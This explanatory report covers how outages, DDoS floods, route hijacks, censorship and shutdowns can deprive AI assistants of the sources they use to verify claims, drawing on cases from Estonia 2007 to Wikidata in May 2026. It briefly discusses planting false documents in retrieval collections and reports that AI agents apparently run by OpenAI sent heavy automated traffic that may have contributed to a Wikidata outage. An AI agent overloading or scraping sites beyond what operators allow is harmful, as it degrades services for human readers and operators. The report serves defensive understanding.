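# Attacks that cut AI systems off from the sources they use to verify claims

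## How AI systems look things up to check a claim

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude learn from a large body of text collected up to a certain date. To answer a question about anything later, or to check a claim against a source, an assistant has to fetch outside documents or data when somebody asks. Engineers call this retrieval, and they call an answer grounded when it rests on the retrieved evidence and not only on the model's training. Grounded answers depend on websites, databases and networks that the AI company mostly does not run. An adversary can take those sources offline, get them blocked or dropped from search results, bury them under false pages, or alter their contents.

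None of this requires access to the AI system. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) starts its review of 135 studies from the premise that an attacker can interfere with only the outside material, without changing the model or the user's question. Governments, vandals and criminals interfered with websites in all these ways before chatbots existed, so much of the evidence comes from cases in which nobody was targeting an AI system.

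### How many people rely on it

Only a minority of people get news from chatbots. In a Pew Research Center survey, 15% of US adults said they did so at least sometimes in August 2026, up from 9% in 2025, while 65% said they never did (Haner, *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots*, 2026). Internationally, weekly use rose from 7% to 10% in a year, according to the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026). The Institute's *Overview and key findings of the 2026 Digital News Report* (2026) reports no growth in the United States, unlike Pew. They may both be right, because Pew asked about general habit rather than weekly use and ran its survey later.

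Many more people get AI answers without opening a chatbot. *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* (Eddy, 2026) found that 77% of US adults come across AI summaries in search results at least sometimes. *How Americans Use Search Engines to Get News* (Reed, 2026) reports that seven in ten US adults get news through search engines, often to learn more about a story or to find out whether it is true.

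Chatbot users also check claims, but they often ask the chatbot to do it. The Reuters Institute found that a third of people who use chatbots for news ask them to assess the reliability of a source. Across 27 countries and territories, 9% of respondents used chatbots for news and 4% said they always or often clicked through to the original story, so more than half of the users did not do so regularly. *AI is becoming an information gateway* (Simon, 2026) describes a nine-country survey in which 75% of people who asked AI factual questions trusted the answers. Most used AI to get a quicker answer, and only 21% said they used it because its information was more reliable than what they got elsewhere. Many readers will therefore not check whether the evidence behind an answer is missing or false.

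### One question, step by step

Take one question, typed during a war by somebody with family nearby: "Has the bridge in town X been destroyed?"

Software run by the AI company first determines whether to search at all. Live search uses computing power and slows the reply, and for many questions the model's training is enough. Companies do not publish how this routing works. The Tow Center, a journalism research group at Columbia University, examined a routing failure in *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026), an article in the Columbia Journalism Review. Hours after US forces captured the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro in January 2026, the magazine Wired asked ChatGPT about it, and ChatGPT replied, "That didn't happen." Two days after the raid, the Tow Center asked the same question, and ChatGPT searched the web and answered correctly. The Tow Center concluded that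 the error came from the decision about whether to search, not from the age of the training data. That is probably right, although OpenAI could also have changed the routing in those two days, or news coverage could have grown. This explanation does not involve an attacker. In the bridge example, the equivalent failure would be to answer without searching, from training data in which the bridge is still standing.

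If the system does search, the model rewrites the question as one or more queries. A query in English may miss the town's own notice in another language. Modern search engines reduce that risk by matching on meaning instead of exact words. But Microsoft's *Grounding at scale*, an engineering account of the company's retrieval service for AI systems, says the matching model can fail to capture that text in different languages means the same thing. Later stages can then only partly repair the loss.

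The query goes to a search index, a search company's stored catalogue of web pages. The company's crawler, a program that visits and copies web pages, must have found the town's website and revisited it since this morning. Microsoft reports that its index can make new content searchable within a few milliseconds, but the crawler must first revisit the page and be able to load it. Only pages in the index can appear in the results, and a page must also rank high enough for the assistant to read it.

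Next the system may open the pages, or query a database through an API, an interface that lets one program request data or a service from another. A transport ministry might offer road closures this way. The answer depends on the source's operator, its hosting company and every network in between, and also on speed. Peec AI's *ChatGPT built its own search index* reports that ChatGPT keeps copies of pages because live fetching is too slow to run on every query. Peec AI is a marketing vendor working from outside OpenAI, but the practice would be unsurprising. The drawback is that a copy may predate the strike on the bridge.

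Web pages are often long, so the retrieval service or the AI company cuts them into passages and places the best ones in the model's context, the text from which it composes a reply. Passages can lose necessary information when they are cut from a page. "The bridge is open to traffic," for example, means little without its date. Microsoft's version therefore attaches a record of where each passage came from and enough of the surrounding text to keep it intelligible. Planted documents also cause harm at this stage, because they put an outsider's text into the model's context.

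Finally, the model writes an answer, usually with links. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps and calls tools such as search engines and databases. It may repeat the whole loop many times before answering, and a gap in the first round affects what it looks for in the second. Microsoft compares this with ordinary search, where a person can notice that the results are poor and try again. In an AI system, missing or outdated material leads to reasoning errors, and the reader sees only the finished paragraph.

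The table sets out what can be wrong with the town's website when someone asks about the bridge.

| State of the source | Who controls the part that fails | What the assistant receives |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Down | The site's operator and its hosting company | An error, or nothing |
| Unreachable | Network operators, governments that order blocks, or the site's own rules against automated visitors | An error, although the site works for other readers |
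| Unlisted | The search company | Results without the town's page |
| Outranked | The search company | The town's page, but below the results that the assistant reads |
| Altered | The site's operator, or whoever has broken into its systems | A false statement under a trusted name |
| Stale | The search company, or the AI company if it keeps copies | Yesterday's notice that the bridge is open |

### No evidence and false evidence

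Computer security has long distinguished attacks on availability, which stop people from using something, from attacks on integrity, which corrupt it. An assistant that looks things up has an availability problem when a site is down, unreachable or unlisted, so that no evidence arrives, and an integrity problem when an altered page gives it false evidence. Outranking involves both, because false pages push the true one out of view. Stale pages don't fit neatly into either category. Their text was right when the crawler copied it, but an outage that keeps the crawler away can leave a wrong answer in circulation even though nobody wrote anything false.

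Research on attacks against AI systems has concentrated on false evidence. Of the 64 attack studies that Xu and colleagues reviewed, 42 mainly concern harmful material placed in a collection before retrieval begins, and most of those aim at a wrong answer. Only 4 of the 56 defence studies mainly protect the collection at that stage. The review covers availability, which it defines as the system's ability to answer legitimate questions, but the attacks it lists there mostly plant text that makes a model refuse or perform badly. This literature contains much less on attacks that take a source offline, such as the one on the town's website.

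Losing access to evidence can be enough to make an AI system give a false answer. A well-designed system would report that it could find nothing current about the bridge. A worse one falls back on its training and answers that the bridge is still standing. This helps an attacker who has destroyed the bridge and wants to hide it, because the system's outdated information matches the false claim. To make people believe in a strike that never happened, an attacker would also need to supply false pages.

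False pages work better when the true ones are offline. Suppose the assistant reads five results. On an ordinary day, four come from the town, the regional newspaper, a news agency and the transport ministry, and the fifth is a fabricated report. A careful system can detect the disagreement and weigh four sources against one. If those four are offline, the same fabricated report is the only evidence left. An attack on availability can therefore prepare the way for an attack on integrity, and a state has the means for both. A hybrid campaign is hostile action by or for a state that combines cyberattacks, propaganda and other means, either short of open war or alongside it. The cyberattack can remove the true sources while the propaganda supplies false ones, and this can happen without the two being coordinated.

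### Why a crisis is the hard case

No model's training covers a bridge that fell this morning. The version of ChatGPT in Wired's test had a training cutoff of September 2024, about sixteen months before the raid on Caracas. When retrieval fails, a model can fall back on its training to check old facts, but for new ones this is worse than having no answer, because the model will confidently describe how things used to be.

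In the first hours, perhaps only one municipal notice and one local report mention the bridge. Researchers call a topic with so little reliable coverage a data void, and false pages fill it easily. The assistant also has few sources to compare, whereas the four-against-one arrangement above assumes that four honest sources have already published. Many people then ask about the bridge at once, and a town website that normally gets a few hundred visits a day could fail under the traffic from worried readers and from software fetching pages for others. To the assistant, this would look much the same as an attack.

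According to the Reuters Institute, Google switches off AI Overviews, the generated summaries above its search results, for some kinds of news queries, particularly those about breaking stories. It shows a row of original news reports instead. This leaves readers to check claims themselves, and it still depends on the news sites being online and in Google's index.

### A handful of indexes and reference sites

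Thousands of products now include an AI system that searches the web, but very few companies maintain the indexes these systems search. Brave, a browser company that sells access to its own index of 40 billion pages, counts three large indexes in the West: Google's, Microsoft's Bing and its own. Brave has a commercial interest in keeping that count low, but evidence from the US antitrust case against Google also suggests that few such indexes exist. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, asked to use Google's index in 2024 and Google refused, Fortune (2025) reports, while Google's own Gemini uses that index freely.

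Microsoft says that its retrieval layer supplies most major AI assistants, including Copilot and ChatGPT, and that it built the current version, Web IQ, on Bing's global index. Brave claims to supply most of the ten leading language models, some of which use no other index. MediaPost lists the AI developers Cohere and Mistral among Brave's major customers. Both companies' claims can be true if several assistants buy from both. Neither claim shows whether an assistant would switch to its second supplier if the first failed.

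ChatGPT appears to use a mixture of sources. Peec AI lists Web IQ, licensed partners for local information and several services that copy results from Google. In one test, its product chief picked a website with no search traffic and asked only ChatGPT about it on certain days. Google's own statistics for the site showed a jump on those days. This is weak evidence, because the test covered only one website and Peec AI sells marketing services. But the finding matters when counting sources, because three suppliers that all copy from Google amount to one index. A single cause can then disable or corrupt several sources at once, which engineers would call a shared failure, so having many sources gives less protection than it seems to.

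Access to an index can also end without an attacker. Microsoft closed Bing's public API in August 2025, and Google later sued SerpApi, a company that resells copied Google results. Brave warns that products built on such copies can lose their search abruptly when Google blocks the copying. However, Microsoft now offers Web IQ to outside developers, and OpenAI is testing its own shopping index. The US court has also ruled that Google must share certain index data with qualifying competitors, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Court Endorses Behavioral Remedies, Rejects Structural Relief*. None of these yet gives an ordinary developer a fourth independent index of the whole web.

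Separate indexes can also lead to the same few reference sources, the sites and databases that people rely on to settle facts. Wikipedia is the clearest example. Tarkowski and Valdelli (2026) point out in *Wikimedia, the commons, and the new AI knowledge loop* that AI systems use it both as training text and as a reference to check against, so damage to it would affect them in two ways. Wikipedia's volunteers in turn take their facts from journalism, research and heritage collections. An encyclopaedia entry on the bridge in town X may cite the same regional newspaper that the assistant has already tried to open. If that newspaper is offline, volunteers cannot use it to update the entry either.

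## Knocking reference sites and data services offline

An attacker can knock a source offline without breaking into it by sending it more traffic than it can handle. Security engineers call this denial of service, or distributed denial of service (DDoS) when the traffic comes from many machines, typically home devices and servers that the attacker has hijacked. No one has shown that any of the attackers in the cases below was trying to affect an AI system, so the cases show only what could happen to one.

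### How overload makes a service fail

If a small web server can work on eight requests at a time and each takes a twentieth of a second, it can finish 160 requests a second. If 200 arrive every second, the queue grows by 40 a second. After 40 seconds it holds 1,600 requests, and a new visitor has to wait ten seconds. If browsers and other programs give up after ten seconds, nearly everyone who arrives from then on gets an error, because the server is busy preparing pages for visitors who have already left. Traffic only 25% above capacity can therefore stop almost all useful service. Programs that automatically retry after an error add to the load. A better-designed server rejects the excess requests immediately and keeps serving the rest.

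Some requests also take far more work to answer than others. A server can send a popular page from memory with almost no processing, but a complicated database search may take many seconds. A database can therefore fail under traffic that would hardly affect an ordinary website.

A flood of junk data can fill a site's network connection before it overloads the server. *August 27 TCRF DDoS Attack Postmortem* (Xkeeper, 2026) describes such an attack in August 2026 on The Cutting Room Floor, a reference wiki about unused material in video games. The attacker sent so much data that no legitimate traffic could get through. The flood began to affect other customers of the wiki's hosting company, Linode, which then disconnected the wiki to protect them. Nobody has identified the attacker, but the wiki's operator suspects retaliation because the attack came just after a public quarrel over the site's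 ban on people who visit with AI agents.

When an attack slows a site down, an AI assistant will probably stop using it before human readers do. A person who badly wants a page will wait half a minute and reload it, but software that has to answer within seconds will move on to the next result. A source can therefore drop out of AI answers while its operator still considers it slow but working.

### The Internet Archive

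The Internet Archive is a nonprofit library whose Wayback Machine keeps old copies of web pages, more than 866 billion by 2024. Journalists and researchers use it to find out what a page said before somebody changed or deleted it. In May 2024 the Internet Archive reported that an intermittent attack, then in its third day, was sending it tens of thousands of fake requests per second.

A worse attack came on 9 October 2024. Intruders defaced the Archive's website and stole user data, and floods of traffic followed. Resing's *Internet Archive Under Assault* reports 24 floods against the Archive's network, based on data from the monitoring company NETSCOUT. The first ran from 17:02 to 20:23 UTC. The Archive's staff took the site down to repair its security. The Wayback Machine returned on 13 October, and the main site returned on 21 October in read-only form. Uploads, loans and some other functions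 took longer to restore.

The first flood lasted under three and a half hours, but readers lost the Wayback Machine for about four days and the main site for twelve. Most of the delay came from the break-in, since staff did not want to reopen a site that intruders had already altered once. When a flood is combined with a break-in, an operator may reasonably choose to stay offline much longer than the attacker could have kept it there. The stored collections survived, but this made little difference to someone trying to check a deleted page that week.

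The Record's *Internet Archive restores several services after website defacement, DDoS attack* reports that a group calling itself SN_BLACKMETA claimed responsibility for the DDoS attacks and cited US support for Israel as its reason. The Archive's only connection to that policy is that it is American. A reference source can evidently be attacked for reasons unrelated to its contents.

In 2026, DDoS attacks also hit sites that software developers rely on. AI agents that write software look things up on these sites too. *Understanding the Recent DDoS Attack Against Read the Docs* (Fischer, 2026) describes a massive attack in June on a company that hosts manuals for open-source software. In October, an attack disrupted the main websites, blog and developer portal of Canonical, which makes the Ubuntu operating system. *Canonical Websites Disrupted in Second DDoS Attack This Year* (Kovacs, 2026)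 reports that this attack was smaller than one a few months earlier.

### Outages timed to a crisis

The Archive's twelve-day outage was tolerable because most questions about old web pages can wait. But three well-known attack campaigns took place while people were asking about a riot or an invasion and needed answers quickly.

In April 2007 the Estonian government moved a Soviet war memorial out of the centre of Tallinn, and riots broke out. Attacks on Estonian websites began on 27 April and came in waves for about three weeks, peaking around 9 May, when Russia celebrates its victory in the Second World War. They hit parliament, ministries, newspapers and the largest banks. The biggest, Hansapank, lost its online service for more than an hour. Estonian ministers accused the Russian government, which denied it, and an Estonian court eventually convicted one student.

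Several Estonian operators defended themselves by blocking traffic from abroad. This let Estonians read their own news again, but it cut off foreigners trying to find out what was happening. The same defence today would also block most AI assistants, because their software usually fetches pages from data centres in a few countries. An assistant answering a question about Tallinn could then be unable to use a newspaper that people there can still read.

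The website of Georgia's president was offline for about a day in July 2008, some weeks before the war with Russia. When the fighting started in August, traffic floods hit government sites, news sites and banks. The floods mostly lasted only a few hours each, but they came while foreign newsrooms were trying to establish who had attacked whom. The foreign ministry moved its announcements to a free blog hosted by Google, and the government moved the president's site to a hosting company in Atlanta. The National Bank told commercial banks to suspend electronic services, which stayed off for more than a week.

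The blog was a sensible improvisation, and human readers could learn of it from journalists. An AI system that ranks sources by web address would have more trouble recognizing it as genuine, because the official address was failing and the true statements were at an address anybody could have registered.

On 15 February 2022, nine days before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, floods of traffic disrupted the websites of Ukraine's defence ministry, its armed forces and two large state-owned banks, PrivatBank and Oschadbank. Customers had trouble with online banking for several hours. The same day, Ukrainians received text messages falsely saying that PrivatBank's cash machines had stopped working. Britain and the United States blamed the attacks on the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service. Another wave hit the websites of parliament, the cabinet and the foreign ministry on 23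 February. After the invasion began the next morning, the Kyiv Post, an English-language newspaper, reported constant attacks on its website.

The text messages make this case the most similar to the hybrid campaign described earlier. A customer who doubted the message would naturally have checked the bank's website or app, but these were failing at the time, so whoever sent the messages did not need to forge anything on the bank's pages.

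These campaigns did modest direct damage. Most sites came back within hours or days, and Georgia and Ukraine could still tell the world their side of the story. The campaigns do show that attackers can take official sites down during the hours when people most want to read them. They all predate ChatGPT, so they provide no evidence of how such outages would have affected an AI assistant.

### The Wikidata Query Service in May 2026

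Wikidata is a free database, maintained by volunteers, that supplies Wikipedia with facts about dates, places, people and the links between them. Any program can send its query service a query that combines several conditions, such as which bridges over a certain river opened before 1950, and receive the answer as data.

The service began to fail at 15:10 UTC on Thursday 7 May 2026 and did not recover until 13:50 UTC on Monday 11 May, almost 95 hours later. At worst, half of all outside requests timed out, according to Novaknown's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Ran up a Bill* (2026), which draws its figures from Wikimedia's incident report. Six servers kept answering with data more than 20 hours old.

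The stale data came from a flaw in the service's protection, which Wikimedia's engineers explained on their public bug tracker in *Investigate rdf-streaming-updater consumer failures in eqiad* (Wikimedia Phabricator, 2026). Scrapers, programs that collect data in bulk, were sending so many queries that the underlying database could not answer many users in time. The service has a throttle that turns requests away when the load gets too high. The throttle also turned away the program that feeds in new edits from Wikidata, so the copy that the service searches fell steadily behind. Another safeguard slows down Wikidata itself when that copy is too old, so the heavy load on the query service also made it harder to edit Wikidata.

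For an AI system, the six servers would have been more dangerous than the timeouts. A timeout is a visible failure, but a server that promptly returns yesterday's facts in the usual format looks healthy to a program that does not check their age. If somebody had corrected an error in Wikidata on the Friday morning, a system using one of those servers could have kept repeating the error until Saturday.

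On the Friday, engineers took the overloaded group of servers out of use so that the servers could catch up, but the data began to fall behind again after they were put back. The engineers then limited the heaviest users, but the outage continued through the weekend. They had based the limits on a sample of one in every 128 requests across all Wikimedia projects, and the sample had missed one scraper. On Monday somebody found that scraper in the query service's own logs. After the engineers applied a rule against it, timeouts returned to their normal level. One engineer had written a simple fix for the throttle on Friday but did not want to install it just before the weekend without thinking through the side effects. This was reasonable, but it probably left stale data in place for longer.

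In May, the engineers blamed "aggressive scrapers" and named no company. On 5 October the Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that runs Wikipedia and Wikidata, announced that it had found activity on its sites by agents it believes OpenAI operated. The statement, which Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026) quotes, describes millions of automated requests to Wikimedia's APIs, millions of crawled pages, mostly from Wikidata and the media library Wikimedia Commons, and hundreds of thousands of queries to the query service. This traffic "may have contributed to a partial outage" in May.

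One paragraph of a Reuters story, published by Business Standard as *OpenAI's agents possibly tied to data service disruption in May* (2026), goes further and says that the agents' visits and queries seemed to have triggered the disruption. The foundation's quoted words do not support that, and *Wikimedia Foundation* (Greig, 2026) makes only the weaker claim. OpenAI told Reuters that it appreciated the findings and was working with Wikimedia to analyse the activity.

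On this evidence, the agents could have been anything from the main cause of the outage to a very small part of it. They sent hundreds of thousands of queries, but the foundation has not said how many arrived during the outage. Even 900,000, spread evenly over the 95 hours, would come to fewer than three a second. A few per second could still do real harm, because one difficult query can occupy a server for up to a minute before the service cuts it off. Wikimedia has also not said whether the scraper that the sample missed belonged to OpenAI.

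The service was also fragile enough that an adversary could have disabled it without a large botnet. Novaknown reports that the service's database software, Blazegraph, has had no maintainer since 2018, and that Wikimedia's own engineers call the service operationally fragile. Wikimedia Phabricator's *WDQS high load/lag incident 2025-11-10* (2025) records an earlier overload that lasted over two hours and hit both of its data centres, in which engineers at first could find no obviously abusive traffic. In January 2026 scrapers took the service down completely.

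No public measurement shows what AI systems did with the errors and old data in May. No one has suggested that OpenAI or its agents wanted the service to fail.

### Load from AI crawlers

Ordinary crawling is also straining other reference sites, though nobody intends it to. The Wikimedia Foundation reported in 2025 that its bandwidth use had grown by 50% since January 2024, largely because of bots. Bot traffic takes more resources to serve than human traffic, as The Signpost (2025), the newspaper of Wikipedia's volunteers, explained. Human readers mostly want the same few topics, and Wikimedia keeps copies of those pages in data centres around the world. Crawlers read in bulk, including pages that nobody has opened for months, and requests for those pages have to travel to a core data centre.

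Wikimedia Deutschland's *The Challenge of Generative AI* (2026) says that Wikipedia copes easily with short spikes in traffic around current events, and that the structural problem is the constant mass of bot requests. This is mildly reassuring about how Wikipedia would cope in a crisis. Smaller institutions have less spare capacity. Traffic at museum-digital (2025), which publishes museum collections online, rose from 10–30 requests per second to 500–700 in about a year. Scraping was one of two causes of its most unstable week in about four years, in late November and early December 2025.

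Operators do not always say who caused an outage, and they may not know. Crossref keeps the register of identifiers and publication details for scholarly papers, so it is an obvious place for software to check whether a cited paper exists. Crossref's *Degraded performance on Public and Polite REST API* (2026) reports that high rates of requests took its public API down twice within about an hour on 23 June. The requests could have come from a badly written research script, an AI company's crawler or an attacker.

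### Flooding the fact-checkers

Attackers can overload the people who check claims as well as the machines. In June 2024 the Finnish company CheckFirst and the nonprofit Reset Tech described a pro-Russian campaign they named Operation Overload. Its operators fabricated stories and videos, then emailed more than 800 newsrooms, fact-checking groups and research organisations to ask them to verify the material. Accounts on X tagged fact-checkers with similar requests, and Telegram channels carried the same material, so that a checker who searched for a claim would find it in several places.

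A newsroom that investigated such a claim lost hours of work. If it published a debunking, it also spread the claim to readers who would otherwise never have seen it. Researchers inferred from the pattern of the messages that the senders aimed to waste newsrooms' time. The number of genuine fact-checks that went unwritten as a result is unknown.

AI systems were not the target here either, but they retrieve published fact-checks when somebody asks about a rumour. If fact-checkers spend the first day of a crisis on fabricated requests, AI systems will have fewer fact-checks to retrieve. Filtering out these requests is also harder than filtering network traffic, because they can read exactly like genuine requests from worried readers, which fact-checkers partly rely on to learn what is circulating.

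### What the defences cost

Spare capacity is the simplest protection against overload. It works well against traffic from busy news days and badly written software. But museum-digital would have to run servers all year for twenty or more times its former traffic, mainly to serve machines. Spare capacity cannot protect a small site from a deliberate flood, because the attacker pays little for each extra hijacked device. The Internet Archive hired more staff after 2024 and tightened its firewalls, which forced it to rewrite old software. It also accepted donated help from commercial companies that it could not normally have afforded. A town council or a regional newspaper might not be offered such help.

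Rate limits, which cap how many requests one visitor can make in a given time, are much cheaper. But they depend on telling visitors apart, which the Wikidata engineers found hard even with full access to their own logs. The limits they set in May caught legitimate users, and they later lifted those limits. Novaknown reports that a block they applied in haste in January rejected someone whose program made two requests an hour. Some sites instead slow down bulk scrapers by making each visitor's computer do a small calculation before it gets a page. This didn't help The Cutting Room Floor, because its connection was full before the site could test any visitor.

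Rate limits are a problem for honest AI assistants. An assistant may be fetching pages for thousands of different people, but its requests come from a small set of addresses and look like one visitor making too many requests. In a crisis, the assistant is likely to hit the limit just when a town's page matters most. A tighter limit keeps the page available to residents, and most operators would rightly put residents first.

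Wikimedia's product chief, Selena Deckelmann, argues that AI companies should at least make their systems easy for site owners to identify. Otherwise, she warns, the pressure on sites "can block human visitors by overloading systems and causing outages" (quoted in Muncaster, 2026, *Wikimedia Says Rogue AI Agents Abused its Platforms*). Accurate labels would let an operator slow one AI company's bulk crawler and still admit its live lookups. Attackers will not label themselves truthfully, so labels help mainly with unintended load. The foundation also sells heavy commercial users a separate interface, Wikimedia Enterprise, that packages the same public data. This looks like the most promising arrangement for large reference sources, because it moves legitimate automated traffic off the public site and brings in money for servers, but few small sites have anything that AI companies would pay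 for individually.

Many frustrated publishers have blocked automated visitors. More than 340 local news sites in the United States now limit the Internet Archive's access to their stories, Techdirt reports, citing an analysis by the journalism site Nieman Lab. The large publishers that began the trend did so because they feared AI companies would scrape the Archive for training data. The Archive's crawler does not itself threaten these publishers, but it is one they can block.

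Only a very large network can absorb a very large flood of traffic, so most sites that want real protection hire a company that owns one. Visitors connect to that company, which discards the junk traffic and passes on the rest. It can often show a stored copy if the site itself fails. Cloudflare is the best-known of these companies. *4.2 Tbps of bad packets and a whole lot more*, by Yoachimik and Pacheco, reports that Cloudflare's network could carry 296 terabits per second in 2024, about seventy times the flood in the title. Floods have grown a great deal since, but Cloudflare is still far better able to withstand them than a lone web server, which they would easily overwhelm.

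### One supplier, many sources

Nearly 20% of all websites were behind Cloudflare in 2024, according to Yoachimik and Pacheco. Filtering traffic on that scale makes each site harder to take offline, but a failure at Cloudflare could take them all offline at once.

An attack in 2016 had already made many sites unreachable by disrupting a different kind of supplier. Dyn ran part of the Domain Name System, which translates a website's name into the numerical address that computers need to reach it. On 21 October that year, three waves of traffic from hijacked devices hit Dyn for about five and a half hours in total. Users across North America and Europe could not reach Twitter, Reddit, CNN, The Guardian and many other sites. The sites' own servers were running normally, but browsers could not look up their addresses. CNN and The Guardian are editorially independent, but both relied on Dyn, so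 one attack could cut a reader off from both.

Cloudflare also had an outage on 18 November 2025, but no attacker caused it. A database change doubled the size of a file used by Cloudflare's bot-detection system, and the software that handles customers' traffic could not load the larger file. Websites around the world returned errors from about 11:20 UTC, and Cloudflare's engineers first suspected a huge DDoS attack. Most traffic was flowing again by 14:30, and everything was back to normal shortly after 17:00.

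ChatGPT was among the services that failed that morning, and people who could not open it knew they had no answer. An assistant running on a different network would have kept answering, even with a large share of the web missing from its sources. To notice this, its designers would need to record which companies each source depends on.

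## Sources that exist but cannot be reached or found

During the Dyn attack, CNN and The Guardian were publishing as usual, but many browsers could not find them. Even without a flood of traffic, someone can make a source impossible to reach or find by interfering with the network path to it or with its listing in a search engine. Many publishers also choose to block AI systems, which is not an attack.

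### How traffic finds a website

Before opening a page, a computer gets the site's numerical address from a resolver, a server that an internet provider usually runs. If the resolver doesn't have the address stored, it looks it up in stages, starting with the root servers, which hold the directory of endings such as .com and .org.

The request then crosses several independently run networks. Each network announces to its neighbours which blocks of addresses it can deliver to, and the neighbours pass the announcement on. Many networks still accept these announcements without checking them. If two announcements overlap, routers follow the one that covers the smaller block.

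A network can attract traffic meant for another network by announcing addresses it has no right to. Engineers call this a route hijack, and it can happen by accident. In February 2008, Pakistan's government ordered a block on YouTube, and Pakistan Telecom carried it out by announcing some of YouTube's addresses as its own. The announcement leaked abroad, and much of the world lost access to YouTube for about two hours.

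On 20 June 2025 an unauthorised network announced routes to several root servers. *Preventing Internet Route Hijack with SIDRops Technology* (2025), from the IETF, the body that writes the internet's technical standards, reports that the false routes lasted about 90 minutes. Some computers in the region sent their lookups to impostor root servers and got bogus answers.

Three weeks later somebody hijacked addresses belonging to LACNIC, the registry that records who holds internet addresses in Latin America and the Caribbean. *RPKI vs social engineering* (2026), published by APNIC, the equivalent registry for Asia and the Pacific, describes three hijacks of about 20, 15 and five minutes. The first sign was a user's undelivered email, which looked like a routine fault, so the staff planned to investigate the next day. The first hijack was long over by then. The attacker had posed as a small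 Indonesian internet provider using forged documents, which a multinational carrier had accepted.

A much longer hijack in August 2026 hit Softaculous, which makes software for web hosting companies. Madory (2026) reconstructs it from routing data in *Latest BGP Hijack Targets Hosting Software Vendor*. Softaculous's servers used addresses in a block of 65,536 that the hosting company Hetzner announces. Somebody announced 256 of them, and routers followed the narrower route. Hetzner took nearly 12 hours to announce the same 256 itself. The hijack resumed the next evening and lasted until Hetzner announced them again. The attacker used the hijack to obtain a valid website certificate and send some customers a malicious update.

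Nobody has linked any of these hijacks to an attempt to mislead an AI system. An assistant would lose access to a hijacked source only if the networks between its data centre and the source accepted the false route. Readers elsewhere might still be able to load the page, so an AI company could not rely on their complaints to learn of the problem.

### What signed routes and signed domain records prevent

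The holder of a range of addresses can publish a signed statement naming the network that may announce it. Other networks can then reject announcements that contradict the statement. Operators had published 344,209 of these statements by the end of 2025, 23% more than a year earlier, according to NANOG's *RPKI's 2025 Year in Review*. The IETF concludes that this check would have stopped the root server hijack at the start if the neighbouring networks had applied it. The check also limits accidental hijacks. Madory saw it help in June 2026, when a block on Telegram in India caused one, much as Pakistan's block on YouTube had.

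Signed routes offer much less protection against a determined attacker, because the signed statement covers only the network where a route begins, and a hijacker can forge that origin. The Softaculous hijacker forged Hetzner as the origin, and Hetzner's statement allowed announcements as small as 256 addresses, so the false route passed the check. Madory argues that the route would have spread much less if the statement had been stricter. The IETF is also working on signed lists of each network's providers. APNIC thinks these would have made the LACNIC hijack far harder, though the carrier would still have needed to check the forged company documents.

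Many networks do not check routes, and APNIC's *Understanding stealthy BGP hijacking risk in the ROV era* (2025) predicts that checking will remain partial for the next decade. Partial checking can hide a hijack from its victims. If a network's neighbours reject a false route, the network never receives it, but its traffic may still reach the hijacker through a network further along that accepted the route.

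Signed domain records, known as DNSSEC, protect the name lookup. A domain's owner signs its records, and each level of the directory, starting from the root, authenticates the level below. A resolver that checked the signatures would have rejected the false answers in June 2025. However, rejecting a false address does not supply the true one, so an attacker who only wants to make the source unreachable may still succeed. DNSSEC also fails if an intruder takes over the owner's account and publishes false records with valid signatures. Most domain owners have never signed their records.

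### Governments that block reference sites

A government can block a site by ordering internet providers to drop traffic to it or to remove its name from their resolvers. Russia has built a national version of the domain name system, and in February 2026 at least 13 websites disappeared from it, including YouTube, The Moscow Times and Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty. Human Rights Watch's *Russia* (2026) explains that anyone who looks up one of these sites there is told that it does not exist. Meduza's *This was Russia today* (2026) calls this the first documented mass deletion from the national records, though YouTube's removal did not block it completely. An AI system would probably retry after a timeout, but it may permanently discard a source that appears not to exist.

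Until 2015 governments could block single Wikipedia articles, and Iran blocked hundreds. Wikipedia then encrypted all its traffic, so a censor can see that somebody is reading Wikipedia but not which article. The censor has to block all of it or none. Turkey blocked every language edition from April 2017 to January 2020 over an English article that described the country as a sponsor of Islamic State and al-Qaeda. China has blocked every edition since April 2019.

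Russia may do the same. In November 2026 its prosecutor general's office warned the Wikimedia Foundation that it could be declared an "undesirable organisation", which would mean blocking its websites, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Russia warns it could ban Wikimedia as ‘undesirable organisation’* (2026). Kolomychenko (2026) argues in *What Will Happen if Russia Designates Wikipedia as “Undesirable?”* that the Kremlin has failed both to control Wikipedia and to develop a viable domestic alternative. The Moscow Times' *Access Restored to Wikipedia in Russia After Overnight Outage* (2026) reports that many Russians had already lost access to Wikipedia overnight on 28 August, but such a short outage may not have been deliberate.

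These blocks mainly affect people and machines inside the country. An assistant with servers in Russia would lose access to Wikipedia, as its users would, but one that fetches pages from American data centres would not. A block can make the source worse for everyone, though. The economists Xiaoquan Zhang and Feng Zhu found that after China blocked Chinese-language Wikipedia in October 2005, contributors outside the block reduced their contributions by 42.8% on average.

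On 25 February 2026, Indonesia ordered a narrower block, telling providers to cut off the address Wikimedia users log in through. The Signpost (2026) reports that Indonesians could still read Wikipedia and edit it without an account. But no one in Indonesia could log in or create an account, and editors already logged in would gradually lose access as their sessions expired. An assistant could open Indonesian articles as easily as before and might not detect that they were going out of date.

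### National shutdowns

A national internet shutdown can make a country's own sources unreachable from the rest of the world. The digital rights group Access Now and its partners counted a record 313 shutdowns in 52 countries in 2025, 125 of them related to conflict. The count, in Access Now's *When repression meets resistance* (2026), includes blocks on single platforms as well as complete blackouts.

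Iran's internet shutdown of June 2025 was hard to recognise from abroad. Cui's *When Networks Stay Up, But Services Disappear* describes how a research group randomly sampled services across Iranian networks and compared the results with normal periods. Most of the networks still appeared in global routing data, but many web, email and domain name servers inside them had stopped answering outsiders. Monitoring routes alone would therefore have shown Iran as online. The shutdown began with two local disruptions, spread nationwide and ended unevenly.

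Iran shut down its internet twice in 2026, for most of January and then from 28 February, when the United States and Israel began attacking the country. In the second shutdown, traffic fell to well under 1% of its previous level and began to recover only after 87 days, according to Cloudflare's *Iran Internet partially restored May 2026* (2026). On 28 May, international traffic was still at about 60% of its level before the January shutdown, according to measurements cited in Filterwatch's *Network Monitoring May 2026* (2026).

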